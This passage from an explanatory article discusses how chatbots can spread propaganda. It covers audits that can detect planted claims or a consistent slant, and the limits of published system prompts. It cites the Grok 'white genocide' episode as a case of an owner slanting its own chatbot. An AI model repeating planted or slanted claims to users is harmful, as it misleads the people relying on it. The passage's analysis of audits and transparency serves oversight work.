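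| Audits of answers | Can reveal planted claims that chatbots repeat | Same | Can reveal a consistent slant |

Switching from a commercial chatbot to an open-weight model removes only the first two obstacles. The operator still has to reach people, so platforms and news editors remain useful defences even if every model will write propaganda.

A chatbot's owner already has an audience and controls the model, its instructions and the records. Google's framework defines misuse in terms of "threat actors" exploiting its models, a description that does not naturally fit Google slanting its own chatbot. Publishing system prompts would help, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode in May 2025. But outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and the prompt would not reveal a slant introduced in training.
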